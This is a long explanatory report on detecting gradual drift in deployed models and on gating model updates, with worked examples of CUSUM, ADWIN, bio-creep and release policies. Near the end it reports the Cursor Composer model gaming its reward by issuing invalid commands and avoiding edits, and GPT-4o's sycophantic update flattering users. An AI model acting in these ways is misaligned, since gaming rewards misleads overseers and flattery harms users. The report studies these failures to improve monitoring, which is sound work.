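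The Page–Hinkley test also uses a running average. *Detecting Domain Shifts in Myoelectric Activations* (Sun, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes the test as adding up the differences between the observations and their running average, and firing when the total stays above a tolerance. If the average includes all past data, steady drift eventually triggers the test. If the average discounts old data at rate a, the gap between the data and the average again settles at v/a. The test usually subtracts an allowance k from each difference, as CUSUM does, so a drift slower than ak adds nothing to the total on average.

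ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, adjusts the length of its window to the data. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that users needn't guess how quickly the data will change. It keeps a window of W recent values between 0 and 1, such as a record of a classifier's errors, and looks for a split into an older part of length n₀ and a newer part of length n₁ whose means differ by more than

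ε = √(ln(4W/δ) / (2m)), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

The parameter δ controls false alarms. If ADWIN finds such a split, it drops older data. If not, the window keeps growing.

Suppose an error rate rises by v per step throughout a window of W steps. The means of the two parts then differ by vW/2 wherever the window is split, and equal halves give the lowest threshold, √(2 ln(4W/δ)/W). With δ = 0.002 and a rise of 0.01 percentage points per step, the difference reaches the threshold after about 2,300 steps, when the error rate has risen by 23 points. At a tenth of that speed, it reaches the threshold after about 11,000 steps, when the error rate has risen by 11 points. Both figures are large because ADWIN's threshold is conservative, but slower drift again triggers an alarm after a smaller total rise.

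Until its first alarm, ADWIN behaves much like a detector with a fixed reference. It then discards some of the data that showed where the drift began. It can fire again if the drift continues, but the new alarm reflects only the change relative to the data it kept, so an operator who reads only the latest alarm could greatly underestimate the total drift.

A test can also look for a trend across the whole record, without dividing it into reference and recent data. Hinder and colleagues prove that drift exists exactly when the data and the time of observation are statistically dependent. A simple check for linear drift is to fit a straight line to all n observations. The estimated slope has a standard error of about √12 / n^1.5, which shrinks as the record grows. A slope of 0.001 standard deviations per step reaches three standard errors after about 480 steps, when the inputs have moved by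 0.48 standard deviations. Repeating the test every day would require a higher threshold, but any steady linear drift would still cross it eventually.

### Tests on abrupt and gradual drift

Experiments that compare detectors often use relatively quick changes. In one test by Ross and colleagues, the data stayed stable for 200 observations, then the correct labels gradually reversed over the next 100. They retrained a classifier whenever a detector fired. With a nearest-neighbour classifier on one data set, accuracy was 82% for their chart, 80% for a sequential test of the error rate, and 87% for a method that compares a classifier trained on all the data with one trained on recent data. When the change was abrupt, accuracy was between 89% and 92% for all three methods, though with different false-alarm settings.

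They don't claim that this result extends to concepts that change continually, with no stable period. They don't expect any of the methods they compared to perform well in that case, and recommend a group of classifiers that adapts to the changes instead.

Khan and Sadaoui tested 15 methods, of which 11 were stand-alone detectors and four were groups of classifiers. Each artificial stream had 40,000 observations and three changes, and in the gradual streams each change took 1,000 observations. They scored the classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures below are for Hoeffding trees, decision trees that learn from one observation at a time, and are averaged over three streams of each kind.

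| Method | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's exact test on recent and past errors | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| EWMA chart | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| ADWIN | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Adaptive random forest | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The stand-alone detector that did best on abrupt drift tied for last on gradual drift. The differences on gradual drift are small, however, and on two of the three gradual streams every stand-alone detector left the classifier with a score between 0.47 and 0.52, about as good as guessing. Khan and Sadaoui used windows of 50 observations. Even if a change turned every correct answer into an error, the error rate in these streams would rise by only about 0.001 per step, or roughly 0.002 to 0.003 standard deviations. This is well below the limit of 0.012 for two adjacent windows of that size with z = 3.

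This is weak evidence about detection itself. The AUC measures how well the classifier performs after retraining, so it combines the effects of missed changes, late alarms, false alarms and the quality of the retraining. The evaluation doesn't include CUSUM or Page–Hinkley. Khan and Sadaoui also tested detectors on two streams of real data, but the results for one family of detectors are almost identical to those for another, which makes them hard to trust.

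The adaptive random forest did much better because it keeps updating a group of trees and replaces those that perform badly. This helps keep predictions accurate, but a safeguard has to alert somebody that conditions have changed, and a system that adapts smoothly may stay accurate without alerting anyone. These methods also need the correct answer soon after each prediction, which the pharmacy usually doesn't have.

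### The price of a fixed reference

A trigger with a fixed reference also fires on harmless changes. At the pharmacy, questions about hay fever rise every spring, so a trigger that compares requests with January's would fire each time. If a harmless change is permanent, the trigger may never stop firing.

Sun and colleagues found something similar with the electrical muscle signals that can control artificial hands. They used recordings of ten people performing the same grasps in two sessions a day over five days. In one analysis, they took an early stable stretch of the recording as a fixed reference and measured the KL divergence between it and later stretches. The divergence seldom stayed low, even though the people were using their muscles normally. Some jumps coincided with a new session, so the measure responded to the changes of interest, but it also responded to many other things.

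They then tested standard detectors, including CUSUM, Page–Hinkley and ADWIN, on changes of person or session. In most set-ups the false-positive rate stayed above 90%, even after they tuned the sensitivity. They scored their best set-up by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of changes detected, and is 1 for a perfect detector. A detector based on bounds for averages scored highest, at 0.409. If it detected every change, about three in four of its alarms were false. CUSUM scored at most 0.051, and Page–Hinkley and ADWIN at most 0.02.

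The best set-up gave every detector a score that was itself relative to a rolling window, so the comparison of fixed and moving references isn't clean. But Sun and colleagues' explanation would apply to a fixed reference too. Signals varied more within one person's recording than between people, and successive values depended on each other, whereas most stream detectors assume independence. If each random deviation carries over nine tenths of the previous one, long cumulative sums vary about 4.4 times as widely as they would with independent deviations, so a threshold set for independent data gives far too many alarms.

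Designers can't always correct this by choosing a lower false-alarm rate in advance. Ross and colleagues found that one method, with the same settings, gave a false alarm every 600 observations on one data set and every 285 on another. Their own chart avoids this problem by adjusting its threshold to the estimated error rate, but it still assumes that errors are independent.

The usual response to an alarm can then undo the advantage of the fixed reference. In Ross and colleagues' experiments, the system discards its old data and starts learning again when their chart raises an alarm. Khan and Sadaoui's general procedure also retrains the classifier on recent data and empties the store. Resetting makes sense after a single abrupt change, but during a slow drift each reset accepts the drift so far as normal. Suppose CUSUM monitors a drift of 0.001 standard deviations per step with f = 0.0001,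 and the system adopts the current data as its new reference after every alarm. It would reset about 26 times in 10,000 steps. The inputs would move 10 standard deviations in total, but typically only about 0.4 from each reference before the next reset.

False alarms can also turn a fixed reference into a moving one if people respond to them with resets. Suppose the pharmacy checks its requests daily and one check in twenty gives a false alarm, so staff get one about every 20 days. If they tire of investigating and make the latest data the new reference each time, the share of requests about the injection rises by only about 1.4 points between resets, which is less than its ordinary variation. The year's rise of 26 points would then pass in about 18 small steps. Sun and colleagues counted false alarms but didn't study how people respond to them, so this loss of vigilance, often called alarm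 fatigue, is this report's inference.

To avoid constant alarms without forgetting earlier data, the chain could keep January's data when it adopts a new reference and report the distance from both. A pharmacist who reset the alarm in early July because of hay fever requests would still see that requests about the injection had risen by 13 points since January.

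## When detected change is harmless and harmful change is invisible

A fixed reference can show how far the pharmacy's requests have drifted, but not whether the assistant's answers have become worse. More questions about the injection are harmless if the assistant answers them well, and a dangerous change may not affect the requests at all.

### The same requests, a different use

Suppose 40 customers a week ask how many clicks of the injection pen give half a dose. In January, 38 are following a doctor's advice to start low, and two are sharing a pen with a friend, which can spread infection. Then the price goes up, and by December, half are following a doctor's advice and half are sharing pens. The wording, number and timing of the questions haven't changed. Giving only the number of clicks was right for nearly everyone in January, but now the 20 customers sharing pens need a warning first.

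No detector that monitors only the inputs can respond to this change, whatever its design. It computes its decision from the inputs and a reference, so if the inputs have the same distribution as before, its decisions do too:

P(alarm | change) = P(alarm | no change).

The right-hand side is the false-alarm rate. Even CUSUM fails, however long it runs, because each request is equally likely before and after the change and so adds no evidence. The strong claim therefore holds for input monitors and this kind of change, but not because the change is slow. The monitors would also miss it if all the customers began sharing pens overnight.

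Real cases are seldom this clear-cut. People who share pens might ask different follow-up questions, which a detector that reads whole conversations could pick up. But the problem does arise in practice. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained to predict COVID-19 deaths on data from patients seen before there were vaccines. Once most people are vaccinated, the model dangerously overestimates the risk, even for a patient whose scan looks just like an earlier patient's.

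### Why the right answers come late

To detect such a change, somebody has to compare the system's outputs with the right answers, which researchers call labels, or with what happened afterwards. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, note that a diagnosis or outcome may come weeks or months after a prediction, and that hospitals often can't afford to pay people to label cases. Security companies have the same difficulty with malicious software. According to Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, suspicious programs wait in long queues for automated analysis, and human analysts are even scarcer.

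Even when labels arrive promptly, collecting enough of them to detect a change takes time. If the assistant's error rate rises from 2% to 4%, the pharmacy needs about 440 checked answers to have an even chance of seeing a rise of three standard errors. A pharmacist who checks 20 answers a week would need 22 weeks.

The labels can also mislead. In an example adapted from Kore and colleagues, a hospital checks an alert system each month on 90 men and 10 women, to match its patient population. It finds seven false alerts among the men and two among the women, or 9% overall. If the population changes to 90% women, the true rate rises to about 19%, but the old sampling plan still gives 9%. An input detector would help here because it could warn the hospital that the sample no longer represents its patients.

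Some changes in the right answer can be detected without statistics. When the regulator halves the maximum dose of the injection, it publishes the decision, and an employee who updates the assistant that day does better than any trigger. Other changes, such as customers starting to share injection pens, happen without any announcement.

### A small category in a large stream

A change can also escape notice because it affects very few requests. Suppose questions about accidental overdoses in small children make up 0.1% of the pharmacy's traffic, and their share triples over a year. The overall mix of requests then shifts by 0.2 percentage points, a tenth of the ordinary weekly variation in questions about the injection.

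With 10,000 requests a week, however, overdose questions rise from 10 to 30. A count of 10 varies by about 3 by chance, so a trigger that counted this category would detect the full rise within a week. A trigger that averaged a novelty score over all requests would need about 25 weeks, even if overdose questions scored three standard deviations above the rest. The average would rise by only 0.006 standard deviations, and that difference would reach three standard errors only after about 250,000 requests.

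Errors in a rare category are harder still to find. If overdose questions made up 0.1% of traffic and the assistant began to get all of them wrong, its overall error rate would rise from 2% to about 2.1%. Detecting that rise with random checks would take about 180,000 labelled answers, but checking ten answers to overdose questions would make the problem obvious. However, the pharmacy can only count or sample a category that somebody has thought to define.

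In *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*, Aguiar and Cano (2023) tested nine detectors on 2,760 artificial streams. The detectors monitored a classifier's errors and received every label immediately, an advantage the pharmacy lacks. The table gives the share of changes that two of the better detectors caught.

| What changed | ADWIN | Page–Hinkley |
|---|---|---|
| Part of one class | 22% | 64% |
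| All of one class | 39% | 76% |
| Part of several classes | 30% | 71% |
| All of several classes | 43% | 76% |

Most of the nine detectors did worse when only part of a class changed, although three did slightly better. Two others caught over 90% of changes in every category, but they did so by raising alarms almost constantly, and one gave about 63,000 false alarms per stream when nothing had changed. Even ADWIN's alarms were right less than a tenth of the time. The streams mixed sudden and slow changes, and the partial changes probably affected far more than 0.1% of the data, so these figures may overstate the detectors' chances of catching a rare category that changes slowly.

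Kore and colleagues found that detection also depends on which patient group is growing. They compared two sets of 4,000 chest X-rays and replaced a growing part of one set with images from a single group. Their most sensitive detector responded when 5% of the images were replaced with those of patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. The researchers don't know why the groups differ. The younger group was rarer, at 6% of patients compared with 62% for the older group, but rarity doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the detector was better at noticing extra inpatients than extra outpatients even though inpatients were more common.

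### Alarms and losses in hospitals

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers compare input alarms with measured performance on real patients. Because the pandemic began abruptly, these comparisons provide evidence about whether alarms indicate harm, but not much about slow drift.

Kore and colleagues used 239,235 X-rays from hospitals in Mississauga, Ontario, and a classifier that looks for 14 findings. Their detector compared 500 recent images, along with the classifier's outputs for them, with 500 from an earlier period. The detector raised an alarm some time after the first wave of COVID-19 began, and again some time after it ended. Yet the classifier's AUC stayed about the same throughout, so by that measure the change was harmless. But the program that extracted the labels from radiologists' reports predated the pandemic, and COVID-19 was not among its 14 findings. The stable AUC therefore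 shows that the classifier still recognised the old findings, but does not show how well it served patients with the new disease.

*Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* reports that the AUC of a model predicting which emergency department patients would need admission fell from 0.856 before the pandemic to 0.826 during it. The study's methods could detect a change in the data, but could not formally establish whether the relation between patients' details and their admission had changed too.

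Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals, using a model that predicts death within two weeks. Their detector needed no labels because it compared only the model's outputs. It found no shift when they compared the pandemic period as a whole with earlier data, but it found one in April 2020 when they used a rolling 14-day window. When two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a blood test for heart damage, the detector found nothing. It did find shifts when a hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests. With these shifts, the model's AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases. After one of the changes, it also fell by about 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system, although that estimate is less certain. Retraining the model in response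 to alarms significantly improved its performance during the pandemic.

So an input alarm is a good reason to check performance, but a poor measure of harm. Kore and colleagues recommend using one to prompt checks where labels are expensive, so that the hospital pays for a full evaluation only after the detector fires. This saves money, but the pharmacy would never discover the pen-sharing this way, because the alarm wouldn't go off. Routinely labelling a small sample of answers would reveal such problems, though slowly.

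Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to build an alarm that ignores harmless change. Their method, D3M, works in three steps:

1. During training, it learns a range of plausible final layers for the model instead of a single one.
2. Before release, it samples variants from this range and records how often the most dissenting variant disagrees with the model on familiar data. It repeats this many times to get a set of normal disagreement rates.
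3. After release, it computes the same rate on new inputs and fires if the result is higher than, say, 95% of the normal rates.

Plausible variants should agree on inputs that are new but easy, and disagree where the training data no longer determine the answer. The normal disagreement rates are a fixed reference, so slow drift can accumulate relative to them. Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M detects harmful shifts and resists flagging harmless ones, but only under assumptions about how the data and the right answers change. D3M monitors only inputs, so the disagreement rate doesn't change when the same requests are put to a different use.

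Other methods estimate the error rate itself without labels. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that estimates were more reliable when they used the mix of labels in the training data as a reference, rather than the mix of the detector's recent outputs. With the training labels as the reference, most estimates stayed within 0.1 (10 percentage points) of the true error rate. That is accurate enough to detect a collapse in performance, but not a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%.

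### When slow change is easier to follow

Slow change can be an advantage for a system that retrains itself. In gradual domain adaptation, a model trained on labelled data predicts labels for new, unlabelled inputs, and a new version trains on those inputs with the predicted labels. The new version then labels the next batch. For example, a model trained only on upright handwritten digits misclassifies most digits rotated by 60 degrees. But it still classifies nearly all digits correctly at 3 degrees, so it can learn from those and then move on to 6 degrees.

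Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, compared gradual self-training with simpler approaches on images of digits rotated by up to 60 degrees and on American school portraits classified by sex. The portrait model was trained on photographs from 1905 to 1935 and tested on ones from 1969 to 1973.

| Method | Accuracy on turned digits | Accuracy on later portraits |
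|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 32% | 75% |
| Own labels, final data only | 33% | 77% |
| Own labels, all new data at once | 38% | 79% |
| Own labels, one step at a time | 88% | 84% |

Their theory gives conditions under which this works for simple linear classifiers. At every stage, some classifier must separate the two classes with a margin γ, apart from a few errors. Between stages, no input may move further than a distance ρ that is smaller than γ, and the class proportions must stay the same. Under these conditions, the loss after one round of retraining is at most 2/(1 − ρ/γ) times its previous value, plus terms for the best achievable loss and for limited data.

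If each step is a fifth of the margin, that factor is 2.5. Even with unlimited data, an initial loss of 0.1% could reach 24% after five steps, and after seven the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The loss itself can also grow exponentially. Kumar and colleagues construct a sequence in which it doubles every two steps until it reaches one half. They also show that retraining a model on its own labels can make it worse even when the data haven't changed.

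Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove a milder bound under more general conditions. If ε₀ is the initial error, T the number of steps, n the number of inputs per step and Δ the average distance between one step's data and the next, the final error is at most

ε₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT)),

where O and Õ hide constants and, in the second case, logarithms. Errors now add up instead of multiplying. TΔ is the length of the whole path, T/√n is the error that the model's own labels add along the way, and the last term shrinks as the model sees more data. For a fixed start and end, there is therefore a best number of steps. In experiments on four data sets, the error first fell and then rose as Wang and colleagues added steps. But a drift without an end makes the path longer every month, so this guarantee eventually runs out too.

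More recent work supports the basic idea. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes a test in which a model moved from digits at 0 degrees to digits rotated 60 degrees, with a single intermediate set in between. It reports the best results when that set was rotated about 30 degrees, and worse results when the model went straight to 60.

But the advantage disappears when only the proportions change. Kumar and colleagues also gradually raised the share of digits turned by 55 to 60 degrees, over 20 stages. Step-by-step retraining then reached 33.5%, against 33.0% for going straight to the final data. The mix changed slowly, but each digit was either nearly upright or almost fully turned, so the model was never trained on angles in between. The pharmacy's injection requests also change only in proportion. Its Sunday updates, which train the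 assistant on its own best-rated answers, resemble self-training, but they would include no requests intermediate between the familiar and the unfamiliar. Self-training couldn't follow the spread of pen-sharing either, because the assistant would keep labelling the same question with January's answer.

Retraining a language model safeguard on its own labels can work well under favourable conditions. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels cut misses from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless requests. It did as well as retraining with human labels for every request. Piet and colleagues assume that the right label for a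 request never changes and that attackers don't adapt to the detector. They warn that the method fails against completely new kinds of attack, for which they propose a separate monitor.

A less encouraging example is DroidEvolver, a system that detected harmful Android apps and updated itself on its own labels. Alam and colleagues recount that when later researchers tested it with a realistic share of harmful apps, it trained on its own mistakes and made more of them, and its performance suddenly collapsed. A trigger that compared each version's predictions with the labels it had trained on could have missed this, because both would contain the same errors. Alam and colleagues propose a method, ADAPT, that sets separate confidence thresholds for harmful and harmless apps and includes the original human-labelled data in every monthly update. It did better than competing methods on five data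 sets.

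## Checking each new version against the last

DroidEvolver got worse by training on its own mistakes, and any system that retrains itself runs a similar risk with every update. Developers therefore usually put a gate before release. They run the update and the current version through the same tests, and release the update if no significant regression appears. This gate is also a shift-triggered safeguard. Its score is the difference in test results, its action is to hold the update back, and its reference is the current version, which changes with every release.

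### How small losses add up

Each Sunday night, the pharmacy could test the new version of its assistant on 10,000 requests that it should refuse, such as those for prescription medicines from people without a prescription. Suppose the January version refuses 95% of them. That figure depends partly on which requests are in the test, so it has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or about 0.22 percentage points. If each version gets a fresh sample of requests, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 0.31 points. The gate can't reliably distinguish two versions unless their scores differ by about twice that, or 0.6 points.

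Now suppose every update loses 0.05 points. The table compares the usual gate with one that always uses the January version as its reference.

| Releases since January | Correct refusals | Chance of a flag against the previous version | Chance of a flag against the January version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.95% | 4% | 4% |
| 5 | 94.75% | 4% | 12% |
| 12 | 94.4% | 4% | 47% |
| 20 | 94.0% | 4% | 87% |
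| 100 | 90.0% | 3% | over 99% |

The usual gate would flag 2.5% of updates that changed nothing, so flagging 3% or 4% of updates would not alert anyone. After 100 releases, the assistant answers 10% of the requests it ought to refuse, twice as many as in January, although each version looked as good as the one before. Finding "no significant difference" between each version and the next doesn't rule out a large difference between the first and the last. A moving reference for data has the same weakness. A gate that keeps January's version as its reference has about an even chance of raising a flag after 12 releases, so the strong claim fails for changes in the weights as well.

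A larger test would need about 1.5 million requests for each version to have an even chance of detecting a single loss of 0.05 points. The pharmacy could reduce this number by giving both versions the same requests and counting only those on which they disagree. If they disagree on 1% of requests, about 150,000 requests in total would be enough, but this is still fifteen times the size of the original test.

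The usual gate also lets more updates through when a developer tests less. With 1,000 requests, it would hold back a new version only if that version scored at least about 1.9 points below the old one. Drug trials often use a stricter rule, called a non-inferiority test, in which the maker has to show that any loss is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. If the pharmacy set the margin at 1 point, a new version tested on 10,000 requests could score at most about 0.4 points below the old one and still pass. With 1,000 requests, it would have to score at least about 0.9 points above the old one.

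This gives developers a reason to test thoroughly, but it doesn't stop small losses from adding up. An update that really loses 0.05 points would pass the larger test about 87% of the time, and it would pass an even larger test more often, because the loss is well within the margin.

### Bio-creep

In drug trials, if each new treatment only has to be non-inferior to the latest one, a series of successful trials can end with a treatment much worse than the first. Medical statisticians call this "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied whether it would also affect medical software whose makers could release updates under rules agreed in advance. They expected the risk to be greater than for drugs because software is quick and easy to change.

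They simulated software that gives a yes-or-no answer about a patient. Its sensitivity is the share of ill patients it identifies, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. An update counts as acceptable if neither measure falls by more than 5 points and at least one improves.

In one simulation, the proposed updates slowly get worse over 200 time points. Each update lowers one measure by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, alternating which measure falls. Two updates in a row therefore leave both measures 1.25 points lower, even though each was acceptable compared with the version it replaced. In another simulation, the proposals improve for 15 time points, then decline and improve in alternating spells of ten time points until time point 100. The table gives averages over 50 runs. Results for specificity were almost identical.

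| Policy | Slow decline: updates approved | Slow decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: updates approved | Rise and fall: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
| Compare with the current version | 8.9 | 71.5% | 2.7 | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 1.2 | 77.9% | 42.4 | 74.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions | 1.0 | 77.8% | 1.9 | 79.9% |

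During the slow decline, comparing each new version with the current one led to a loss of about seven points of sensitivity. A better statistical test would not have prevented this, because the policy made the wrong comparison at each step.

Comparing each new version with the first largely prevented the slow decline but worked badly in the second simulation. The first version there was poor, so once the software had improved, almost any later version could pass, including ones that had lost much of the improvement. A fixed reference protects only the level of performance at which it was set, so a developer who wants to protect later gains has to add references as the system improves.

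The policy in the last row does this by requiring each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, so the margin counts from the best approved result on each measure. Unless an update is wrongly approved, results can't fall more than 5 points below that best, however many updates follow.

### A budget for errors

Frequent testing is also a problem because a policy that runs enough tests will eventually approve a bad update by chance. Feng, Emerson and Simon call an approval bad if the update is unacceptable compared with any previously approved version, and they design two policies that limit how often bad approvals occur.

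The policy that compares each proposed update with all approved versions assigns each update a maximum chance of wrongful approval. These maximums can add up to at most 20% over any window of 15 time points. If the maker proposes an update at every time point and divides this budget evenly, each update gets about 1.3%, whereas the simpler policies allow 5% per test. An update's share becomes available again once its tests have left the window.

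The policy tests each update against the oldest approved version first, then against newer ones, and stops at the first failure. Since an update must pass every comparison, adding comparisons doesn't increase the chance of approving a bad one. In the slow decline, this policy made no bad approvals in any of the 50 runs, while the policy that compared only with the current version made an average of 1.2 within its worst window.

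The second policy lets a maker earn more budget through improvements. An approved version becomes the new benchmark when tests show that it is better than the previous one, and the policy limits the number of bad approvals relative to the number of benchmarks. It counts benchmarks rather than approvals because a maker could easily inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two equally good versions. In the two simulations above, the two policies gave nearly identical results.

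Both policies delay good updates as well as bad ones. In a simulation where the maker retrained the same model on a growing dataset, every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95%. But average sensitivity over the 40 time points was 92% when every update was approved, 84% when each update was compared with the current version, and 82.5% under either budget. Patients who come while a better version is waiting for approval are assessed with a less sensitive one.

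In another test, each proposal was four points better than the current version. Average sensitivity was 77.1% when proposals were compared with the current version, and 75.3% and 75.7% under the two budgets. The gap between the final versions is 4% in the paper's text, but in its results table they all end at about 80%.

The protection also has a time limit. If the window never ended, updates would permanently use up the budget until the policy could hardly approve anything. Feng, Emerson and Simon conclude that neither policy can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggest a comprehensive review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

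### When the patients change too

Most of these results assume that the patients and the source of the data stay the same. The researchers also simulated versions whose performance rose and fell over time. When the versions rose and fell together, a bad update looked bad throughout, and the budget still kept bad approvals rare. It failed when the ranking of the versions kept changing. Updates that were worse on average sometimes looked better for a while and were approved, and average sensitivity fell to 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for a system that never updated. The researchers recommend checking that the ranking is reasonably stable before using either policy.

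The pharmacy can't take this for granted. Suppose its January version answers 95% of January's requests correctly but only 85% of December's, because it learned from few questions about the injection. A December version that answers 88% of December's requests correctly passes a comparison with the January version. If no other version scores higher, it is the best available, yet customers get worse answers than they did in January. A minimum score would reveal the decline, and a stored set of January's requests would show whether the assistant had lost a skill.

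### A new version every five hours

In March 2026, the company Cursor described updates far more frequent than the pharmacy's. Its Composer model writes and edits software inside a program for developers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how Cursor retrains the model on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. RL, or reinforcement learning, makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high reward. Cursor had already used the method on Tab, an earlier model.

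A cycle has four steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. It turns the users' reactions into rewards.
3. It calculates from the rewards how to adjust all of the model's weights.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests and releases it if there are "no significant regressions".

The cycle is short because the method works best with data from the version being trained. Data from older versions would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour beyond the point where it helps.

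Cursor also ran A/B tests, in which different users receive different versions. With Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. If these changes built up over many releases, each release must have contributed very little.

At one release every five hours, a loss of 0.05 points per release would add up to 5 points in three weeks, but a comparison with the first version would have an even chance of detecting it after two and a half days. An error budget of 0.2 bad approvals per 15 releases allows about one in every 75 releases. That is one every six years with monthly updates, but one every 16 days at Cursor's fastest pace. If expert reviews were two years apart, there could be 3,500 releases between them, with nearly 50 bad approvals within the budget.

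Cursor's model also learned to exploit gaps in its rewards. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid tool command. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since this spared it a bad reward. Cursor fixed this by counting such commands as failures.

A less obvious problem was that the model began to edit code less often. It could get a bad reward for a poor edit but not for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Asking is often right, but nothing in the reward limited it. Jackson and colleagues write that the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if they had not intervened. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, after which the share stabilised.

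They credit monitoring over time, rather than the tests before release, with catching the problem. A chart of the edit rate shows the latest version beside much older ones, not just the previous one. But the company is describing its own success, and it doesn't say how many releases had the habit before anyone noticed. A steep fall is also easier to spot than a loss of 0.05 points per release, and the chart could show the problem only because someone had chosen to record edits.

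Jackson and colleagues argue that real users provide a safeguard that simulated training lacks. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas users trying to get work done will object to the cheating. That is plausible for code that doesn't run, but less plausible when a bad answer pleases the user, as a pharmacy customer might be pleased to get a medicine without a prescription.

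### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. An update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately, combines them in one model and then evaluates that model for release. The April update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

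The combined model did well in most tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. It completed the release on 25 April, saw by 27 April that the model was behaving badly, and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

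This case involved a single release, and the change was large enough for people to notice within days, so it is a poor example of gradual drift. Small changes did add up, but within one update rather than over a series of them. The case is therefore evidence that changes can pass separate checks and still combine badly, but it is not direct evidence that a long series of releases, each compared with the last, leads to the same result.

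Comparing the update with the first GPT-4o, or with every approved version, would have revealed the sycophancy only if OpenAI had measured it, because a gate can detect a loss only in something its tests cover. In response to the incident, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions and allow behavioural problems to block a release.

A slower change might not have been discovered so quickly. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. If the same shift in behaviour had been spread over all of them, users would have had a smaller change to notice each time, and the A/B tests might have favoured every step. This is speculation, but a reward based on approval would push behaviour in the same direction at each update, so the small changes would add up.

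### Which systems change their weights in use

Most widely used language models do not yet work like Composer. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers train them in large stages before release, and that telling a chatbot it did well doesn't change its weights. It also reports a prediction by Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Yet in December of that year, Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) still said that the reasoning models businesses use can't learn continuously from a company's knowledge. The article profiles a start-up that sells a remedy, which is a reason for some caution, but its account agrees with Transformer's.

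Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that AI companies are throwing away their most valuable data by not learning from deployment. He also describes the opposing view that updating the weights may be unnecessary if a model can keep months of experience in the text it reads during a session. In that case the model's behaviour could still drift, but a gate that tests only new weights would miss it because there would be no new weights to test.

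TikTok updates its recommendation models every few hours to keep up with users' changing interests, according to HackerNoon's *How TikTok-Style Feeds Learn What You Want in Minutes*, a secondary account that draws on papers by the companies. This is the same pace as Cursor's, but TikTok serves far more people.

Smaller companies can buy a similar service for language models. In January 2026, Datawizz (2026) announced a product that turns users' corrections and other results into training data. The customer decides how often to retrain. Before release, the product checks each update against current traffic and a baseline set of tests. Current traffic shows whether the update suits today's users, but it changes as they do, so only the baseline tests could protect against slow decline. The company's announcement gives no results.

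It is unclear whether Cursor still retrains Composer every few hours. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* presents a later model as a separate release and doesn't mention the five-hour cycle. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the product became Grok Build on 30 November. It doesn't mention the cycle either. Elon Musk's companies have planned frequent new models, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*, but these are separate releases rather than online updates.

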